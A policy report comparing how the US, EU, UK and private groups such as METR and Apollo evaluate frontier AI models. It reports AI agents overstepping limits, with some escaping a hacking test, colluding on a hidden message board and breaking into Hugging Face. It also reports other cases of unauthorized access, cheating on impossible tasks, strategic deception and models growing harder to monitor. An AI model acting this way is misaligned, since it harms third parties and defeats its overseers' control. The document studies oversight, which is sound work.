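If a tester asks a model how to solve a hard engineering problem in nuclear weapon design and gets a detailed answer, a university physicist could probably tell whether the answer is plausible. But the danger depends on whether it is correct, and only someone who knows how real weapons work can judge that. The Atomic Energy Act classifies that knowledge from the moment anyone creates it, so the people who have it need a government clearance.

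The test needs protection for the same reason. The questions reveal which problems are hard, and the answer key contains the solutions. Even a list of the model's marks would help a bomb-maker, because it would show which of the model's answers to trust. An AI company therefore can't run the test on its own computers with its own staff, and has to send the model to the testers instead.

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a pilot that Anthropic, the model's developer, had arranged. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot then moved on to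 a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025.

After a year of testing, the two sides began to work on safeguards as well, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes. The result was a classifier, a program that labels a conversation about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning. The difficulty is that a student of reactor physics and someone trying to build a weapon may ask similar questions. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* explains how they went about it:

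1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that a conversation might be dangerous.
2. Anthropic developed a classifier from the list.
3. The developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test it, which avoided using real customers' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and helped to refine it.

This division of labour let Anthropic build the filter without learning how weapons work, and let the NNSA check it without reading what Claude's users had written.

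The classifier was 96 percent accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). If that figure comes from the 300 or so artificial prompts, the classifier made about a dozen mistakes. The figure is a poor guide to how often an alarm will be right in ordinary use, because almost all real conversations are harmless. If one harmless conversation in a thousand set off the classifier, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Anthropic had put the classifier on part of Claude's traffic by August 2025. It reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that early data looked good, but that is the company's assessment of its own product.

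Outsiders can check even less of the original testing, since what the models knew is presumably secret. The NNSA supplied the indicators and refined the classifier in the joint work, so it is no longer an independent judge of whether the classifier works. Sandia has the same problem with the accident program it wrote for the NRC. The NNSA could reduce this problem by having different people do any later assessment.

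The classifier also works only while a company runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so the government mainly needs to know what such a model can do before its developer releases it.

### What the laboratories add, and what they may lack

The laboratories' most distinctive contribution is their cleared weapons experts, but they also have computing power. In 2024 they ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and DOE offered Commerce access to classified cloud systems. Some laboratories also have realistic models of physical systems. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic, their partner in the project, reported that this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. Such a simulation lets an evaluator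 see whether an attack would disrupt the plant, which written questions can't show.

In April 2026 Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, and the Department of Energy's energy security office, CESER, launched a testbed called Mjölnir. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), a utility, equipment supplier or researcher uploads an AI model that helps run or plan the energy system, then subjects it to simulated attacks. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it compares with other models.

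Mjölnir is good evidence that a laboratory can turn specialist knowledge into a test that many people can use, but weaker evidence that DOE is ready to test frontier models. Users have to upload the model they want tested, and most utilities can't do that with the most powerful models because they only rent access to them. The testbed also gives nobody the authority to block a model's use on the power grid if it does badly.

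Testing a frontier model well also takes skills that a weapons scientist may not have. As IFP explains, evaluators must experiment with the software around a model to find the best it can do. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or whether the question was faulty. The laboratories have plenty of AI researchers, but there is little public evidence of how many do this work. CAISI has staff who do, but probably too few to lend any to DOE.

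Speed may be a bigger problem. The NNSA's work with Anthropic took 16 months from the first tests to the announcement of the classifier, during which the company released several new models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government may get 30 days or less with a model before its release. Much of the 16 months must have gone into working out a method, and repeating an existing test is much quicker, but testers can only do that if the test still suits the new model. IFP expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic given how quickly new models have made earlier tests outdated.

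Private partners don't necessarily work faster. CAISI's predecessor agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and the first one appeared in October 2026, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and reviewers with doctorates checked the questions. They didn't need weapons clearances because of the kind of chemistry involved. Scale has since run the test on about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly, and models mostly answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

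The laboratories' spare capacity is uncertain too. Their supercomputers exist mainly for weapons work and science, and the memorandum reserves no time on them for testing AI models. The same people and machines are also needed to build and use AI, which DOE funds on a much larger scale than testing.

### The laboratories as partners and customers

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and put DOE in charge. The next month DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations to work on the mission, including all five companies that let CAISI test their models. By April 2026 DOE had announced $293 million in competitive funding for it, about 20 times CAISI's annual funding.

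Some laboratories also use the companies' products. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A laboratory that has built its research around a company's model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Its managers may also be slow to conclude that a type of model is dangerous when their own department is urging scientists to adopt it.

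None of this shows that a laboratory has softened a finding. But the NRC requires laboratories to disclose potential conflicts of interest, while the 2024 memorandum has no rule on them. DOE may have internal rules that cover some of these conflicts, but the memorandum gives CAISI no right to ask which AI companies a laboratory's testers also work with.

Moving a test to another laboratory wouldn't solve the problem in the nuclear case, because only Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia specialize in weapons, and CSIS reports that all three are bringing AI into their work. It would be more practical to bar staff who test a company's models from joint projects with that company. The drawback is that staff learn how the newest models behave by working on those projects.

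CAISI has an indirect link to this network through its parent agency, NIST. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026 and signed a separate memorandum with DOE's Office of Science. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) describes the memorandum as a way to combine AI expertise in fields such as quantum science. NIST assigned two of its projects to other centres, for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), so CAISI's testers need not be involved.

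There is still a good case for the partnerships. The government had no legal power to demand a model, so it could test Claude in a top secret environment only because Anthropic chose to cooperate. An arm's-length tester might have reported a weakness and left the company to deal with it, whereas the NNSA helped build a safeguard that other companies could copy. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

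CSIS argues more broadly that AI companies and the laboratories both gain from working together. AI companies are short of good new data, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific data and can produce more with simulations that few others can run. In return, the laboratories get better tools for finding faults in ageing weapons or defending computer networks. CSIS also warns that every new partner gives hackers another way in. A spy who only wanted to steal a company's model might break into systems close to nuclear weapons work, and the US could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack.

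These are strong reasons for the laboratories to work with AI companies, but who should judge the companies' models is a separate question. The nuclear experience suggests keeping some capable testers who have no stake in the partnerships. CAISI could be that group if it had more people, or the government could pay private evaluators.

### The June 2026 order and what followed

Until the summer of 2026, CAISI and DOE could do little about a worrying test result except tell the company and the rest of the government. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that created a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to fall under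 the framework. If it was, the government would get up to 30 days' early access, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The center often criticizes the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in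 June, and an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare also described a de facto licensing system.

Just Security, another legal site, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be right, but a court can only rule if somebody sues. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July, 19 days after losing them, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have ended. A company also has little reason to sue the government when it needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

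The government now has some power to delay a model, but technical experts don't seem to have much say in how it is used. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company had to withdraw it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among cabinet members, White House officials and business leaders. Japan's NISA also had an expert body available but based its decisions on other considerations, although in that case it left the companies alone.

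CAISI's findings became less visible at about the same time. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, the Associated Press described the stop as still in place. NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, so the stop may not cover everything. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret. As a result, outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with the government's decisions, whereas readers in France can when ASNR publishes an expert opinion beside its decision.

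In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could help decision-makers understand test results, and some people hope it will bring CAISI more money. But it also puts the testers close to officials who want US companies to stay ahead, so critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings.

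The laboratories' role in the new framework is unclear. The framework's only known test concerns cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency has its own experts on those, so the laboratories may have a smaller role than in the nuclear, chemical and biological work under the 2024 memorandum.

### Proposals to give DOE a formal role

The most far-reaching proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came before the order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at DOE, which could include classified tests, and require developers to take part if their models exceed a certain amount of training computation. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including the model itself, and couldn't release a model without complying. Violations would cost at least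 $1 million a day. Within about a year, the energy secretary would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress.

The bill would fix the weakness of the 2024 memorandum by legally requiring DOE to test models and companies to cooperate. But DOE now also runs the Genesis Mission, so giving it this job would recreate for AI the mix of promotion and regulation that Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. It might be better for the laboratories to run the tests and another agency to decide what to do about the results.

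Other proposals keep Commerce in the lead. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to DOE, the defence department or the state department, partly because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth. That is an odd reason to choose DOE, which has at least as strong an interest in the success of AI.

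A Senate bill would set up a programme of AI testbeds shared between agencies, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Most of what the bill covers would remain voluntary.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded laboratory. This would come closest to the external technical support organizations used in nuclear safety, with long-term staff who work mainly for the agency that needs the answers. However, the laboratory would take years to build, and for questions about nuclear weapons it would still have to borrow DOE's experts or hire them away.

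None of the bills has become law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

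## European Union and United Kingdom: contractors, expert panels and a state institute for AI testing

The European Union already has the kind of legal power over AI models that the US bills would create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to these models, restrict their availability and fine their providers. It acts through its AI Office, which has few people who can test models and so buys or borrows much of the technical work. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a large team of testers but, like CAISI, sees unreleased models only because the companies allow it.

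### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

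Before those powers took effect, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to use them. She said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In August the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of advanced models had 71 people between them. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these units during 2027, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports. Even then they would fall well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

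The EU AI Office has been slow to fill senior posts. In 2025 it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office had attracted some strong researchers, including one from UK AISI.

The AI Office also promotes AI. The European Commission lists units in the office for robotics, innovation policy and health alongside the two that enforce the rules. The EU has given one office both the promotion and the regulation of AI, jobs that the US separated for nuclear power in 1974.

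### Experts from outside the office

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU and closely associated countries. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

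Panel members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. During that time they may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules are stricter than the 2024 US memorandum on AI testing, but they can't do much about an expert who hopes to join an AI company afterwards.

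The panel advises on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them, and it helps national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" without being asked. This is a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or may be powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules. But the panel is not a technical support organization, because its members are individuals with other jobs.

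Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can come from the panel or elsewhere, but must meet the same standards of expertise and independence.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is the nearest EU counterpart to a national laboratory. Its researchers have studied how to classify general-purpose models and what benchmarks can reveal about systemic risks. It also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps the Commission enforce its rules on large online platforms. The JRC has no power to decide cases under the AI Act, but the AI Office can get its advice without a tender. The AI Office has to compete for the JRC's time, however, because the JRC serves the whole Commission, on subjects from farming to nuclear safety.

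The Commission department that contains the AI Office also gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the law could have required the company to do so.

### The 2025 tender

In 2025 the AI Office invited contractors to bid for €9.08 million of technical work on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the tender's six lots. Five cover particular risks, and their winners have to run workshops on how harm could come about and develop tests for it. The sixth is for software and infrastructure to run evaluations. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of four lots:

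| Subject | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m |
| Cyberattacks | €2.0m |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8m |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m |

That leaves about €2.3 million for the sixth lot and the remaining risk lot, on sociotechnical risks such as damage to democratic processes.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, won the first lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which is to develop the biological tests. These announcements describe planned work and contain no test results.

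SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). The EU benefits from that experience, but if the EU and the US get similar tests from the same supplier, they may miss the same danger, as two nuclear teams using the same simulation program can. For nuclear weapons, the consortium is also unlikely to match the classified tests that the US nuclear weapons agency ran on Claude.

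Contractors can't take over the AI Office's judgment. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks, but it keeps the power to demand changes. Someone at the AI Office still has to notice if a biological test is too easy or leaves out the hardest step. The office has 40 safety staff for the tender's six lots, which is fewer than seven people per lot, and they have other work to do.

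### From an alert to a decision

Suppose that, after a company releases a new model in the EU, a member of the scientific panel finds that it gives unusually good help with growing a dangerous virus. The case could then go through these steps:

1. *The panel* sends the AI Office a qualified alert. It identifies the provider and sets out the facts and its reasons for suspecting a risk across the EU.
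2. *The AI Office* decides whether to pursue the alert and informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. *The Commission*, acting through the AI Office, asks *the provider* for documents, such as its own test results. It can fine the provider for false or misleading answers.
4. *The AI Office* consults the board and opens an evaluation. The Commission can appoint *independent experts* to carry it out and can require access to the model, including its source code.
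5. *The experts* test the model, perhaps with a benchmark that *a contractor* such as SecureBio developed. They report to the AI Office.
6. *AI Office staff* judge whether the results show a serious risk. They may discuss remedies with the provider, which can offer binding commitments.
7. *The Commission* decides. It can accept the commitments, require stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

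The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, so the panel's influence depends partly on whether outsiders learn of the alert. The AI Act doesn't stop the Commission from appointing the panel member who raised the alert to evaluate the model. That person may know the subject best but would be checking their own suspicion, so it would be safer to appoint someone else.

### Enforcement since August 2026

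The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The safety questions became urgent after OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission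 could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

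These are early steps in the procedure. Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders calling for the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their own tests. The second request seems more important, because a company can answer every question and still be wrong about its model.

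The Commission may also face a legal obstacle, because experts disagree on whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act's duties centre on models that a company puts on the EU market, and an agent that escapes from an internal test in California may be running on a model that has not been put on that market.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The institute shares the machines with other researchers, so their value is a poor guide to how much computing time it gets. Still, a tester with priority on a supercomputer can run far more trials than one who has to rent all their computing time.

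In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also announced £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory.

UK AISI does much of its testing itself but gives some work to outsiders. It has more than £15 million for research grants, some of which go to outside researchers through a Challenge Fund described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It has also hired contractors for narrower jobs, including a review of its own risk assessment methods. That review cost about £64,000, according to the notice for *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* from DSIT, the science ministry to which the institute then belonged. Outside reviews of this kind are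 sensible and inexpensive, though the client still chooses the reviewer.

Other state bodies also supply expertise. During one of UK AISI's own cyber tests, agents with internet access attacked real systems in a small number of runs. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped it deal with the problem. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations.

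According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and AI adoption in the civil service. This should give the testers easier access to the prime minister, but their new department also wants people to use more AI.

### Who acts on the institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its former ministry (DSIT, 2026). One of its published evaluations compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. The testers looked for closed models that performed about as well as the open ones and measured how much earlier the closed models had come out. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before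 them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a new closed model may therefore have only about half a year before criminals can download a similar model without safeguards. The estimate depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out each model's abilities. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning is also a reason to doubt that the EU's €2 million for cyber tests will be enough.

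This evaluation doesn't seem to have led a company or regulator to change either model. Both come from Chinese developers, and Britain has no regulator that could order a change. Even if it had one, nobody could recall the copies people have already downloaded. The finding is useful mainly as a warning to people who defend computer networks.

Tests of closed models are more likely to produce a fix, because the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government had earlier said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute was helping companies fix such weaknesses before wide release. This is plausible,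 since companies don't want embarrassing flaws in their products, but it is the government's description of its own institute. It is also weaker evidence that companies act on findings that are expensive to address, such as one that would justify delaying a release.

The institute has influence within government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and used it to argue for international rules (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that nobody had reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

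### Powers or expertise

The EU's tender is worth roughly an eighth of one year's funding for UK AISI. The Commission can call on other experts, but contracted expertise is slower to redirect. If a new kind of risk appears, UK AISI can move its own researchers to it the same week, while the AI Office may have to check whether an existing contract covers the work and, if none does, find someone else. Contractors can also leave with what they have learned when their funding ends.

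UK AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models, and this weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked leading companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Until then, its staff and computers were of little use for testing those models. A nuclear support organization doesn't normally have this problem, because the regulator can refuse a licence if the operator withholds the design.

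In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The report calls for legal powers to get access and to halt a deployment, and says that the government, accountable to parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. The committee had also found the institute hard to question. In a letter sent under its earlier name, the Business and Trade Committee, it complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

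Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access, help set standards for British testing firms, and do more research on subjects such as how to verify the actions of AI agents. This would make good use of its staff and reduce the damage from another quarrel with Washington. But the government wouldn't learn from this work whether a model about to be released is dangerous.

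Britain's gap looks easier to close than the EU's. Parliament could pass a law on access within a year or so, whereas the Commission can't obtain a hundred experienced testers by passing a law, and it has struggled to fill even its senior posts. The new UK powers could go to a separate regulator instead of UK AISI, so that companies could still discuss unfinished safety work with the institute more freely than they would with an inspector. However, any such law would depend on American companies complying, and they would lose less by leaving the UK than the EU because the UK market is smaller.

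Burnham has proposed something in between, in which independent experts would check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, responded that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI in its safety work. Burnham said some people at the AI companies had told him that governments needed to intervene.

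## Private and academic evaluators of AI models

A few private organizations test AI models for companies and governments. They have no legal powers and, like CAISI and UK AISI, see unreleased models only when the developers agree.

### What the main evaluators test

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures how much agents can do alone and, more recently, whether they take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. METR's website names about 25 technical staff. Most of its money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and a little comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free.

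Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists 16 rounds of testing between August 2024 and July 2026 that developers cited in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Twelve of these concerned OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. Philanthropists funded much of Apollo's early work, including one grant of about $2.2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal form (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI coding agents.

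Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests how well models can attack computer systems, from getting past antivirus software to running whole operations on their own. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from investors and had annual revenue in the millions. The job directory Simplify lists Irregular as having 11 to 50 employees.

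SecureBio, the non-profit that tests biological risks for CAISI and the EU, also tests unreleased models for their developers. It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, like those that CAISI often gets. It charges some companies the cost of the tests and others nothing, and discloses in each public report whether the company paid.

University groups often write tests that others run, and these tests can matter a great deal even if the groups never see the models being tested. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its agents in July 2026 when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a software flaw allows an attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had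 usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a hidden message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also published most of the terms it worked under.

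OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had hidden their actions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers.

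OpenAI helped write the questions for METR's investigation of the company, whereas in the French nuclear system the regulator wrote the questions for its experts and the operator answered them. METR could establish what the agents had done, but it had no mandate to judge whether it was now safe to let OpenAI continue.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third they got a broader set of 1,196, and also had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't use the model behind about 95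 percent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

To find out whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check for accidental gaps, but it would be less likely to catch deliberate omissions because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deliberately left any out.

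Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it glossed over a plainly malicious act. The team's reliance on Sol illustrates why the IAEA advises nuclear reviewers to use different tools from the company's where they can.

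OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. In exchange, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, and it wrote that OpenAI had not, except where the report said otherwise.

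Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One objected that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has by law when it investigates US plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice, and that the result was much better than having only the company's own account.

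Both sides are partly right. The report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, so it was hardly a whitewash. But its most important limits came from the terms of access, which METR could only ask to change. Before its first visit to OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

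### Payment, access and jobs

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve a fair market price, as in more established industries, at least until the field finds a better way to pay them. Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

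These rules stop a company from buying a good result outright. They do less to keep an evaluator from being influenced by the hope of another contract, a problem TÜV's nuclear experts share to some extent. Apollo's record is mildly reassuring. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

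Selling safety products could push an evaluator toward overstating risk. If Apollo finds that coding agents are dangerous without monitoring, that finding also gives customers a reason to buy its monitoring software. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, with a second to follow if the board grows.

An evaluator's investors can also create a conflict of interest. According to Simplify, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Thrive and Greenoaks led a $1.5 billion funding round for Irregular in September 2026. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, one of Irregular's clients.

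METR avoids most of these problems by refusing the companies' money. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees within limits, but it now refuses these too. METR still needs the companies' goodwill. In its OpenAI report, it stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected its wording and redactions.

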